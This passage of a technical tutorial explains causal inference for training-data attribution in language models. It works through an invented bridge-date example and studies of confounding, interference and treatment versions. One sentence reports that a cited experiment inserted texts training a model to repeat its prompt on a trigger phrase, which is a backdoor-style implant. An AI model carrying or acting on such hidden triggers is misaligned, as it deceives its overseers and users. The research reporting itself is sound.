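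The seed can cause the same problem. Some developers collect more text than they need and choose the training documents at random. If the seed for that choice also sets the initial weights, there is an arrow from S to A, and conditioning on L leaves the path A ← S → θ(a) open. Choosing the documents with a separate, independent seed removes the arrow.

### Loose and strict labs

In an invented example, half of all labs curate their training data loosely and half strictly. Each lab trains one model, and all labs use the same prompt.

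| Curation | Probability that the page is in the data | Probability of "1931" with the page | Probability of "1931" without the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Even without the bridge page, models from loose labs often answer "1931", because those labs collect more of the other pages that repeat the date. Real models can also learn a fact this way. *Rewriting History* removed documents relevant to a fact, which made models less likely to learn it but did not always prevent it.

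Suppose someone compares models without asking about curation. Loose labs trained 80% of the models that had the page and 20% of those that didn't, so the rates of "1931" are

with the page: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

without the page: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

The difference is 0.38. But the page raises the probability of "1931" by only 0.20 in loose labs, and by the same amount in strict ones. Exchangeability given L lets us use the adjustment formula, which weights the two kinds of lab equally in both worlds:

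E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

This gives the right answer, 0.20. The raw comparison was nearly twice as large.

Confounding has reversed the direction of a trend in some experiments. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial languages to see how well the models learned a feature of a language as it became more common in the data. Each language came from a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves at random between states and emits a symbol with each move. Their causal graph goes from automaton to dataset to trained model to performance. It also has an arrow directly from automaton to performance, because they scored each model against the automaton that produced its data. The automaton is therefore a common cause of dataset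 and performance, much as the curation policy is for the labs.

The researchers collected data in two ways. For the correlational version, they generated datasets from many automata and recorded how often a feature happened to occur. For the causal version, they changed the sampling procedure so that each dataset contained the feature a set number of times, whichever automaton it came from. In one experiment, the automata had 50 states and the feature was a particular symbol. Under intervention, the models' error on the symbol fell as the symbol became more common. In the correlational data, the error first rose, peaking at around 250 occurrences, and then fell. Automata that rarely emit a symbol also tend to differ from the others in structure, which distorted the comparison. The datasets had only 500 or 2,000 strings, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reversals happen in ordinary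 text.

### Models that had the page

The average effect covers all labs, including those whose data never contained the page. Someone who wrote the page may care only about the models that trained on it. In the example, 54% of those models answer "1931". To find the page's effect on them, we need to know how many would have given that answer without it.

The quantity is P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1), and we can work it out from observed data:

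P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) = Σₗ P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1, L = l) · P(L = l | A = 1)

= Σₗ P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0, L = l) · P(L = l | A = 1)  (exchangeability)

= Σₗ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, L = l) · P(L = l | A = 1)  (consistency)

= 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34

So the effect among models that had the page is 0.54 − 0.34 = 0.20. The other 0.18 of the raw difference of 0.38 comes entirely from the mix of labs. Without the page, the models that had it would still have answered "1931" 34% of the time, against 16% for the others.

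All the variables in the derivation (L, A and Y(0)) are on the graph for a = 0. The 0.54 needs no second graph, because Y(1) is the observed answer for models that had the page. An older way of drawing an intervention deletes the arrows into A and sets A to 0 for every model, which leaves no variable to record which models originally had the page. Richardson uses this type of quantity, the effect of treatment on the treated, to show that potential-outcome notation can express more than notation that only describes setting a variable. According to Richardson and Robins, node splitting generalises an operation that Robins, VanderWeele and Richardson introduced in 2006 to draw this effect.

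The two effects are equal in this example only because the page helps equally in both kinds of lab. If it instead raised the probability of "1931" only from 0.10 to 0.15 in strict labs, the average effect would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. Among models that had the page, the effect would be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17, since most of them come from loose labs, where the page helps more. Someone who reports "the effect of the document" therefore needs to say which models they mean. Even and colleagues note that their target is the effect on the treated, although they call it the average treatment effect.

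The 0.34 applies to all the models that had the page, whatever they answered. A question about only those that answered "1931" would again be a cross-world question.

### When nobody knows the policy

Now suppose the curation policies are secret. The path A ← L → R → θ(a) → Y(a) is open, and we have nothing to block it with. All we can observe is that half of the models had the page, and that the rates of "1931" were 0.54 with it and 0.16 without. At least three situations fit these figures, if loose labs still include the page with probability 0.8 and strict labs with probability 0.2:

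| Situation | Loose labs: with page, without page | Strict labs: with page, without page | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation has no effect on the answer except through the page | 0.54, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.16 | 0.38 |
| The original example | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The page has no effect | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.033, 0.033 | 0 |

Collecting more models would make the 0.54 and the 0.16 more precise, but it would never distinguish these situations. Schott (2026) makes the general point in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* that when a common cause of treatment and outcome is hidden, two causal models can have the same graph and observed distribution but imply different effects for the same intervention.

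Outsiders are in roughly this position for most models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model entries, each a release or a group of variants, against 24 criteria about pretraining. It classed 27 of the entries as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights but has little access to the data and code. These met about 5 of the criteria on average. Only six adequately described their data-processing techniques, and none broke down the corpus by domain in enough detail.

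The other 14 entries came with substantial access to training code and data. All of them met every criterion on data processing and provided enough for others to replicate the data, which is unsurprising because Islam and Zaman defined the group partly by such access. With these models a researcher could at least try to condition on L, but 14 is a small number to divide by policy and then by whether each corpus had a particular page.

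Newer releases aren't reliably better documented than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within model families and counted 28 cases where a release met a criterion its predecessor hadn't, and 38 where it failed to meet one its predecessor had. For example, the report on the first Llama model listed named data sources with their sampling proportions, but the later Llama reports they reviewed have no equivalent.

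When L is hidden, researchers may still be able to use variables that it affects. Schott explains one such method, proximal causal inference, with a study of flu vaccination and hospital admissions. People who are more careful about their health may be more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to end up in hospital, but nobody can measure carefulness directly. Carefulness also affects how many cancer screenings people attend and how often they suffer traumatic injuries. Screenings don't affect injuries or hospital admissions for respiratory disease, and the vaccine doesn't affect injuries. Any association between screenings and injuries that remains after accounting for the measured variables must therefore come from carefulness, and researchers can use that association to correct for carefulness indirectly.

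For the bridge page, one trace of a lab's policy might be whether its corpus includes an unrelated page from a similar site, and another might be whether its model can answer a question about the history of a different town. The method would require that the unrelated page has no effect on either answer and that the bridge page has no effect on the answer about the other town. Both traces would also have to vary enough with the policy to be informative. These assumptions are plausible for a pair of obscure pages, but much less so for large groups of documents that change the model's general knowledge.

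### When the policy fixes inclusion

A more detailed description of the policy makes exchangeability easier to believe, but it also makes overlap harder to satisfy. Curation rules are mostly computer programs, so the full code of the filters and the full set of pages the developer collected determine whether the bridge page gets in. If L includes all of this, A is a function of L, and the independence A ⊥ Y(a) | L holds trivially, as it did for the clinic that gave a drug to every severely ill patient and to nobody else. It is just as useless here, because no two labs with the same L differ in whether they have the page.

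Schott gives a second version of the adjustment formula that makes the difficulty easy to see:

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σₗ P(Y = 1, A = a, L = l) / P(A = a | L = l)

For a = 1 in the original example, loose labs contribute 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30 and strict labs contribute 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15, which add up to 0.45 as before. If strict labs never included the page, their term would be 0 / 0, which is undefined.

We would then know nothing about how models from strict labs would answer with the page. Their rate of "1931" could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the average over all labs, E[Y(1)], could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, and the average effect anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. The effect among models that had the page is still exactly 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, because all of those models come from loose labs, and some loose labs left the page out. To calculate this effect, we only need every policy that sometimes includes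 the page to also sometimes exclude it. Even and colleagues make a similar one-sided assumption that any document in the training set could have been left out.

For the average effect, L has to be detailed enough to account for the similar pages that come in with the bridge page, but not so detailed that it determines whether the bridge page itself gets in. Given L, whether the page gets in should depend only on chance unrelated to the answer. For example, the local history site might have been offline on the day one developer's crawler visited. A developer can also introduce this chance deliberately by tossing a coin for each page after the filters have run.

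Waiting for the right data to arise by chance is rarely practical. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues considered generating datasets until one contained the desired number of occurrences. The probability of success falls exponentially as that number moves away from what the automaton would normally produce, so they changed the sampling procedure instead.

### Weights as a function of data and seed

Unlike a patient's recovery, the weights are an exact function of their direct causes. If the hardware always does its arithmetic in the same order, then a given corpus and seed can produce only one set of weights:

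θ(a) = g(a, R, S)

Once we know the corpus and the seed, only one set of weights has nonzero probability, so the positivity condition for d-separation to be complete fails. The exchangeability result still holds because d-separation is still valid, but there may be other independences that we can't find using d-separation.

For example, suppose we ask a model about the bridge and then, in a separate conversation, about the town's railway station, with independent sampling draws. Call the answers Y(0) and Y′(0) in the world without the page. They may well be associated across training runs, because some models know more about the town than others. The fork Y(0) ← θ(0) → Y′(0) joins them on the graph. Once we condition on R and S, the two answers are independent, because R and S determine θ(0) and only the sampling draws can still vary. But the fork is still open under the rules of d-separation,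 because we haven't conditioned on θ(0) itself.

Asking one model about the bridge a hundred times gives a good estimate of how often that model answers "1931", but it samples only one training run, because all hundred answers come from the same weights.

*Causal Networks* (2013) describes a simple extension of d-separation that covers the two answers. It also counts a path as blocked when the variables we condition on determine some node on it. This criterion still misses some independences. *Factored space models* (2024) points out that even D-separation (with a capital D), a stronger criterion designed for graphs in which some variables are functions of others, misses independences in some simple cases.

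We can get a counterexample from the training graph by adding summaries of the corpus as separate variables. Suppose a developer samples code and prose independently under a given policy. We add one variable for the amount of Python in R and another for the number of prose pages that mention the bridge. Arrows from R to both variables form a fork. The policy doesn't determine R, so even the extended criterion leaves the fork open. But the two summaries are independent given the policy, because they depend on separately sampled parts of the corpus.

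Researchers can still estimate the effect of the page when the weights are an exact function of the training run's inputs. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) studies what can be estimated when some variables are functions of others, and notes that researchers can always limit the requirement of positive probabilities to the variables that aren't functions of others. The adjustment formula requires even less. Labs with the same policy must sometimes include the page and sometimes leave it out, but each run can have only one possible set of weights.

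## No interference: the run or the document as the unit

The calculations for loose and strict labs treated each training run as a unit and assumed no interference, meaning that what one lab put into its corpus did not affect another lab's model. This assumption is plausible for separate training runs, but it fails when the units are documents in the same run, because every document affects the same weights.

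Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, express the assumption as an equation:

Yᵢ(aᵢ; a₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ; a′₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is unit i's own treatment, and a₋ᵢ and a′₋ᵢ are any two ways of treating all the other units. If the equation holds, each unit has only two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1). Otherwise, each of N units can have up to 2ᴺ, one for every way of treating the whole group. With 300 documents, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for each document.

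### The run as the unit

Suppose the unit is a run and the treatment is the whole training set, D. The potential outcome Y(D) is the answer the run's model would give after training on D. The bridge page and the other documents are then parts of one treatment, like the ingredients of a pill. Two documents may change each other's effects, which statisticians call interaction. But they can't interfere with each other, because interference happens between units and the documents aren't units here.

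Runs can interfere if one model's outputs help to train another. Suppose the first lab's model writes travel articles that mention the bridge, and a second lab adds them to its training set. If the treatment is only whether a lab includes the bridge page, the first lab's treatment affects the second lab's outcome. If the treatment is the second lab's entire training set, Y(D) is the same as before, and the first lab has only changed which D the second lab received.

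The drawback of using runs as units is that there are so few. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that developers now make design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. That model is a single row in the table of potential outcomes, even if it was trained on billions of documents, so there is no other row to compare it with.

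Researchers who can't afford more runs therefore look for more units within a single run. Even and colleagues treat each document as a unit, so one run supplies thousands of units, some included in the training data and some not. The same approach works for the vocabulary, where the units are word fragments and the treatment is whether a fragment gets its own token. In both cases, training on one unit changes the weights the model uses to process all the others. According to König and colleagues, this interference has received little discussion compared with exchangeability.

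### A model made of word counts

A very simple model shows what goes wrong. Its two weights count how often "1931" and "1934" each appear in the training data as the date of the bridge. When someone asks for the date, the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the total count.

The base corpus contains "1931" three times and "1934" four times. Two further documents, the bridge page and a tourist guide, each contain "1931" twice. The variable a₁ indicates whether the page is included, and a₂ indicates whether the guide is included. The outcome Y is the probability of "1931", so we can ignore the sampling draw.

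| Page (a₁) | Guide (a₂) | Count of "1931" | Count of "1934" | Y(a₁, a₂) | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7/11 = 0.636 | 1931 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5/9 = 0.556 | 1931 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5/9 = 0.556 | 1931 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3/7 = 0.429 | 1934 |

The page adds 0.636 − 0.556 = 0.081 if the guide is in the data and 0.556 − 0.429 = 0.127 if the guide is absent (the differences use unrounded values). Both numbers are correct, and "the effect of the page" could mean either.

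Removing either the page or the guide from the full corpus leaves "1931" as the top answer, but removing both changes it to "1934". Someone who tests documents one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the top answer.

The effects differ because the model turns the counts into shares, and two more mentions change a share less when there are already many. This doesn't depend on randomness or on the complexity of a neural network, since the model has no seed and its counts add up.

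### The document as the unit

If the page and the guide are separate units, the outcome for each is the probability that the model gives to the date in that document. Both documents contain the same date, so in this example their outcomes are always equal.

What is Y(0) for the page? It is 0.556 if the guide is in the data and 0.429 if it isn't. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, say that under interference Y(a) is not well defined, and they replace it with outcomes that depend on everyone's treatment. They also describe several effects that one can define with these outcomes. For the page, these are:

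- The unit-level effect changes the page's inclusion and holds the guide's fixed. It is 0.081 with the guide present and 0.127 with it absent.
- The spillover effect changes the guide's inclusion and holds the page's fixed. With the page absent, it is 0.556 − 0.429 = 0.127.
- The total effect changes both. It is 0.636 − 0.429 = 0.208, which is the unit-level effect with the guide present (0.081) plus the spillover effect with the page absent (0.127).

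Because of spillover, a model trained on the guide gives the page's date a higher probability even if the page was not in its training data. An attacker testing for membership who takes a high score as a sign of it would then wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the page.

Spillover can also be negative. Suppose a third document, which isn't in the training data, gives the date as 1934. Adding the bridge page to the base corpus lowers the model's probability for that document's date from 4/7 to 4/9. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so in any model, raising the probability of one date after a given prompt must lower the probability of something else.

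Ogburn and VanderWeele often divide people into blocks, such as households, and allow interference within a block but not between blocks. The effective sample size is then the number of blocks. All the documents in a training run belong to one block, so even thousands of documents give an effective sample size of one. To get a larger effective sample from a single run, researchers need a further assumption about how much each document can affect the model's behaviour on the others, such as the stability assumption that Even and colleagues use.

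### Splitting both inclusions

A SWIG can represent the word-count model if we split both inclusions. Ogburn and VanderWeele remarked that SWIGs could be applied directly to interference, though they used ordinary causal graphs themselves to save space. Assuming that the base corpus is fixed and that the curation policy, L, affects only the page and the guide, the template is

L → A₁ ‖ a₁ → θ(a₁, a₂) → Y(a₁, a₂)

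together with L → A₂ ‖ a₂ → θ(a₁, a₂). The weights and the answer carry both labels because both interventions affect them.

The random halves, A₁ and A₂, have no outgoing arrows. A path from A₁ can go back to L and forward to A₂, but no further. The pair (A₁, A₂) is therefore independent of Y(a₁, a₂) without conditioning on L.

Compare this with the graph that splits only the page. The guide's inclusion keeps its arrow into the weights, which leaves the path A₁ ← L → A₂ → θ(a₁) → Y(a₁) open. Imagine that half of all labs include the page. Of these, 90% also include the guide, compared with 10% of the labs that leave the page out. The average probability of "1931" is

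with the page: 0.9 × 0.636 + 0.1 × 0.556 = 0.628

without the page: 0.1 × 0.556 + 0.9 × 0.429 = 0.441

The difference is 0.187, which is larger than the page's effect in either situation because it also includes much of the guide's effect. Someone who records whether each lab included the page and the guide can compare labs that made the same choice about the guide, and gets the correct effects of 0.081 and 0.127.

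In real training the policy also affects the rest of the corpus, so we need to condition on L, as in the earlier graph. The other identifying assumptions also have to cover both documents. Consistency now means that if A₁ = a₁ and A₂ = a₂, the observed outcome equals Y(a₁, a₂). Overlap means that every combination of inclusions has some chance of occurring under each policy. If the guide were a copy of the page and the crawler always collected both, no lab would have just one of them, and we could estimate only the effect of including both.

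Tossing a separate coin for each document guarantees overlap, but any one combination of documents can still be rare. With 300 documents, a researcher will almost certainly never see a chosen combination. Joint splitting is practical for only a handful of documents or groups, so when there are more, the researcher has to average over the rest.

### Setting one inclusion and leaving the rest

Even and colleagues do this with what they call the marginal potential outcome:

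Yᵢ(a) = Yᵢ(A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁, a, Aᵢ₊₁, …, Aₙ)

It sets the inclusion of document i to a and lets all the other inclusions fall as they were going to anyway. For the bridge page, this is Y(a₁, A₂). If a coin toss decides whether the guide gets in, the averages are

page included: 0.5 × 0.636 + 0.5 × 0.556 = 0.596

page left out: 0.5 × 0.556 + 0.5 × 0.429 = 0.492

so the average effect of the page is 0.104. This number depends on how often the guide gets in:

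| Chance that the guide is included | Average effect of the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.081 |

The estimand therefore includes the procedure for choosing the other documents. Suppose a developer randomly leaves out half of the pages about the bridge to measure how much each one matters. The result describes a page's effect in a corpus that is missing half of the similar pages. Each page probably matters less in the developer's usual corpus, which has nearly all of them.

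The marginal potential outcome already appears on the graph that splits only the page, where Y(a₁) is the outcome with the page set to a₁ and the guide left to its natural value. The two definitions differ if including one document affects whether another is included. Suppose a deduplication program drops the guide whenever it has kept the page. On the graph, leaving out the page means the guide is included, so Y(0) is 0.556. The marginal potential outcome instead keeps the guide as it was in the actual run. If that run included the page, the guide was absent and stays absent, so the outcome without the page is 0.429. Anyone making a claim about leaving out a page should specify which definition they are using.

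Some questions require setting the inclusion of two documents, even when there are many documents. To define how often a document in the training set would outscore one outside it, Even and colleagues fix one document's inclusion at 1 and another's at 0, and leave the other inclusions random.

### How one document reaches another

Ogburn and VanderWeele distinguish three ways in which one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome. In direct interference, the treatment affects the other person without first changing the treated person's own outcome. Someone who receives cooking lessons and vouchers for fresh vegetables may lower the cholesterol of everyone else in the household, because they all eat the same meals. In contagion, the effect passes through the treated person's outcome. A flu vaccine protects a patient's family by keeping the patient from catching flu. In allocational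 interference, the treatment puts people into groups, and each person's outcome depends on who else is in the group. Runners in a race with several heats may run faster or slower depending on who shares their heat.

Direct interference best describes the effect of including a document. Including the guide changes the weights, which determine the model's score on the page, much as one treated person changes the household's kitchen for everybody. The model's score on the guide doesn't affect its score on the page, because evaluators measure the guide score after training is over.

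If the outcome is the running error on each document, a graph that shows the weights at each training step doesn't need an arrow from one document's error to another's. The program measures its error on the guide, updates the weights to reduce that error, and then uses the new weights on the page. This can look like contagion, where one outcome leads to another, but the earlier weights and the text of the guide together determine both the error and the update.

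Without such a graph, it can be hard to tell whether one unit's outcome affected another's or something unobserved affected both. Bhadra and Schweinberger warn that outcomes measured at a single time aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The weights are such a common cause of the scores on two documents, and they vary with the seed even when the training set stays the same.

Allocational interference is relevant when the treatment is the arrangement of documents. In OPEN-1B's training stream, for example, the end of one document can share a window with the start of the next, so reordering the corpus changes which documents are neighbours without adding or removing any. This is secondary to the question of whether the bridge page was in the data.

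### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, examined how strong interference is in a real language model because they wanted to run ten experiments in a single training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on a machine with eight processors, and made the changes for all ten experiments in that run. One experiment added texts about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, to test whether the model would learn the facts. Others inserted benchmark questions with their answers, grade-school mathematics problems, or texts that taught the model to repeat its prompt whenever it saw a trigger phrase. Altogether the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens.

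The unit here is neither the run nor the document but the experiment, a group of documents with its own outcome measure. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. If this holds, running all ten together gives the same average outcome for each experiment as running it alone. One can then estimate every average effect by comparing models trained with all ten experiments to models trained with none.

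They relate this condition to no interference, but it is weaker in two ways. It concerns distributions, so an individual run's outcome may change as long as the overall pattern over runs stays the same. It also covers only runs in which experiment i is present. The word-count model shows why this second point matters. Treat the page and the guide as two experiments, and let the outcome be 1 if the top answer is "1931". The outcome is 1 with either document alone and still 1 with both. The two experiments therefore count as independent under this definition, and comparing "both" with "neither" correctly gives the effect of adding either document to the base corpus. But removing either document from the full corpus has no effect, so this kind of independence doesn't justify claims about what a model would have answered if one document had been left out of its actual training data.

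Bordt and Pawelczyk's test checks more than their definition requires. For each experiment, they train a partly trained model for another 100 steps, with that experiment's text making up about 1% of the data, and then measure the outcomes of *all* the experiments. They also do this once with all the experiments together. The results form a table with a row for each change to the data and a column for each outcome. An entry off the diagonal shows how one experiment's text, by itself, changes the outcome of another. In the word-count example, the entry for the guide's effect on the page's outcome would be 1, so the test would reveal the dependence that the definition misses.

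To check that the method could detect dependence, they first applied it to ten standard benchmarks, training on the answers to one and testing on the others. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other pairs of benchmarks affected each other, and training on all ten together produced larger gains, on average, than training on each separately.

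They found no such effects among their own experiments. All the off-diagonal entries were small and statistically insignificant, and running all the experiments together gave results close to those from running each alone. The same was true when they started from a model much later in training, used models with 7 and 13 billion weights, or cut the inserted text to 0.1% of the data.

The full training run also provides some evidence. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier work that had used separate runs, and all five reproduced the main findings. Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared the model with one trained from the same initial weights on the same batches, but without the experimental changes. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments didn't touch, accuracy was 55.15% with the experiments and 55.51% without them. But small average differences can hide changes to particular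 answers, as the comparisons between seeds showed, and a qualitative finding can be reproduced despite a fair amount of interference.

The test uses a hundred steps of extra training in place of a complete run, so it could miss effects that build up slowly. It also could not be applied to one of the ten experiments, which asked whether a model can complete a text word for word if that text was absent throughout training. Removing the text for 100 steps makes no difference to a model that has already seen plenty of it. The test can also miss effects that appear only when particular experiments are combined, because it tries them one at a time and then all at once. For each of the ten experiments, the definition involves 511 possible combinations of the other nine, and the test includes only the combination of all nine.

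Noise in the measurements also limits what "no evidence of dependence" can show. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimated that noise by training for 2,000 steps without any intervention and recording how much each score varied. In the larger models, the mathematics score, for example, varied by about one percentage point. A smaller effect would go undetected, and the effect of one document on one answer could be far smaller.

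The same two researchers co-wrote the 2026 paper by König and colleagues, which is more cautious. It describes interference as a central threat to studies that rely on a single run, even when the experimenters control which texts go into the run.

### Similar documents

A second set of experiments does not use the 100-step shortcut. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted three groups of texts into the training data of language models: book passages and other material for studying copyright, biographies and chats for studying privacy, and benchmark questions. They chose at random how often to insert each text, from not at all to 256 times. To see whether the groups interfered with one another, they trained three more models from scratch, each with a billion weights, 100 billion training tokens and only one of the groups. The model trained with all three groups matched each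 single-group model on the tests for that group.

Within a group, however, seeing some questions affected performance on others. In the WinoGrande benchmark, a model has to choose the right word to fill a blank. Models that had seen some of the questions with their answers did worse than clean models on questions that neither had seen. They did worse still on unseen questions that were nearly identical to ones in the training data. On another benchmark, PopQA, seeing some of the questions slightly improved performance on the rest.

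Spillover like this affects what a comparison within one run measures. Suppose a clean model gets 60% of the questions right. A second model trains on half of them and gets 90% of that half right but only 55% of the other half. The comparison within the second model gives 35 percentage points, which is the unit-level effect of including a question when half of the others are in the data. The comparison with the clean model gives 30 points, which is the total effect. Both comparisons are valid, but they estimate different effects, and the 5-point difference between them is the spillover onto the questions that the second model didn't train on.

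These experiments suggest that interference is weak between groups of texts on unrelated subjects and can be strong between groups on similar ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour. Wei and colleagues note that mapping every interaction would be impractical. Both teams inserted texts into the training data of fairly small models, so the size of these effects in the largest models is uncertain.

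The bridge page and the tourist guide are nearly identical. For a question about the bridge, it therefore makes sense to treat all the pages that repeat the date as one unit and include or exclude them together. In the word-count model, removing the group has an effect of 0.208 and changes the top answer. That effect can't be divided uniquely between the two documents, because whichever one we remove first accounts for 0.081 and the other for 0.127.

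## Consistency: which altered training set is meant

A developer who wants to remove the bridge page from a corpus can delete it and train on slightly less text, or replace it with another page. By consistency, if a lab trained without the page (A = 0), its model's answer equals Y(0). This requires Y(0) to have a single value, but the answer can depend on how the page is removed.

### Ways to leave out a page

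"Without the page" could mean any of the following:

- The developer deletes the page and trains on a shorter corpus, so all the later text moves up.
- The developer keeps the page in its place but gives it zero weight in the loss, which we can call masking. No other document moves. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, removed training images in this way. In a language model, a masked page could still have a small effect as context for the next document in the same window.
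- The developer replaces the page with other text of the same length.
- The developer deletes the page and everything that paraphrases it, such as the tourist guide.
- The developer moves the page from one stage of training to another. The final stage is then "without the page", although the model saw the page earlier.

In the word-count model, these changes have the following effects:

| Change to the full corpus | Count of "1931" | Count of "1934" | Y | Top answer |
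|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 7/11 = 0.636 | 1931 |
| Page deleted or masked | 5 | 4 | 5/9 = 0.556 | 1931 |
| Page replaced with text that says "1934" twice | 5 | 6 | 5/11 = 0.455 | 1934 |
| Page and guide deleted | 3 | 4 | 3/7 = 0.429 | 1934 |
| Page moved | 7 | 4 | 7/11 = 0.636 | 1931 |

So the model would still have answered "1931" if the developer had deleted the page, but not if they had replaced it with one giving the other date.

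Moving the page makes no difference here because the model only counts mentions. Real models can partly forget what they learned early in training. If the page's mentions had half as much weight when the page came at the start, moving it there from the end would lower Y from 0.636 to 6/10 = 0.600.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images from the same class. Existing attribution methods gave one of these images a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. These scores are estimates, so the experiment doesn't show how much the true effect of removing the image changed.

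### Versions of a treatment

Medical researchers face the same problem. A hospital may offer "surgery" as one treatment, although a patient's chances depend on which of three surgeons operates. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome if someone sets the treatment to a by means k. If a = 1 is surgery and k is the surgeon, a patient has three potential outcomes under surgery, Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3). The notation comes from earlier work by Cole and Frangakis and by VanderWeele.

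If the version makes no difference to anyone's outcome, we can go back to writing Y(a). VanderWeele calls this condition treatment-variation irrelevance. Otherwise, consistency has to mention the version:

Y = Y(a, k) if A = a and K = k

For the bridge page, Y(0, deleted) is 0.556 and Y(0, replaced) is 0.455, so the condition fails. The same condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Deleting the page rather than replacing it would hardly affect a model's average score on a large benchmark, but it might change its answer about the bridge. A document's position in training also counts as a version, since VanderWeele's versions include different starting times, as *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) points out.

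The statistician Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption" combines two conditions, that no treatment has multiple versions and that units do not interfere with one another. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that if either condition fails, a unit no longer has a unique potential outcome under each treatment.

When there are several versions of leaving out the page, an ordinary comparison measures an average effect over those versions. Suppose many labs use the word-count model with the same base corpus and guide, and a coin toss decides which labs include the page. Half of the labs that leave it out put nothing in its place, and the other half add a page that says "1934" twice. The average of Y without the page is 0.5 × 0.556 + 0.5 × 0.455 = 0.505, so the estimated effect of the page is 0.636 − 0.505 = 0.131. No lab has this effect, because the effect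 is 0.081 compared with deletion and 0.182 compared with replacement.

VanderWeele and Hernán show that this average still has a definite meaning. It compares a world in which every lab includes the page with a world in which every lab leaves it out in its own usual way. Researchers can estimate the average without knowing which version each lab used, but they need to adjust for anything that affects both the treatment and its version, even if it has no other effect on the outcome. In medicine, a health plan might influence both whether a patient has surgery and who performs it. In training, a strict curation policy might make a lab more likely both to drop the bridge page and to fill the gap with an encyclopedia article.

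The estimate applies only where the mix of versions is the same. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) makes this point about consistency for averages, using the example of mothers who start breastfeeding. Some continue for at least three months and others stop sooner, so the average effect of starting depends on the proportion of each. If nine in ten labs, rather than half, replaced the page, its average effect would rise from 0.131 to 0.172.

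An outsider who doesn't know the mix could still say that the effect lies between 0.081 and 0.182, provided that deletion and this replacement are the only possibilities. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) develops a general method that also produces an interval when versions are hidden. It applies to both randomized experiments and observational studies.

If a question is about models that were trained on the bridge page, we only need to define exactly what leaving the page out means. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that multiple versions of a treatment cause no difficulty for the effect on the treated if there is only one version of no treatment. Labs may have included the page at different steps or in several copies, but each model's observed answer already reflects what its lab did.

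### The obesity debate

Epidemiologists disagree about whether a causal question has to specify an intervention. *Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) argues that many studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. The studies don't specify how people's weight would change, and different ways of changing it could lead to different mortality.

The textbook *Causal Inference: What If* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man called Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. Because his outcome depends on how he gains the weight, "if Zeus had gained 20 kilograms" does not define a single potential outcome.

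Consistency doesn't require a completely precise definition of the treatment. A study of exercise doesn't need to specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because scientists agree that the direction is irrelevant. A treatment is sufficiently well defined when experts see no meaningful vagueness left, though later research may prove them wrong.

Randomization doesn't remove this problem. Hernán and Robins describe two trials with identical populations and protocols that don't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital ignores risk and experience when assigning surgeons, and many high-risk patients die. Each trial correctly estimates the effect of surgery as performed in that trial.

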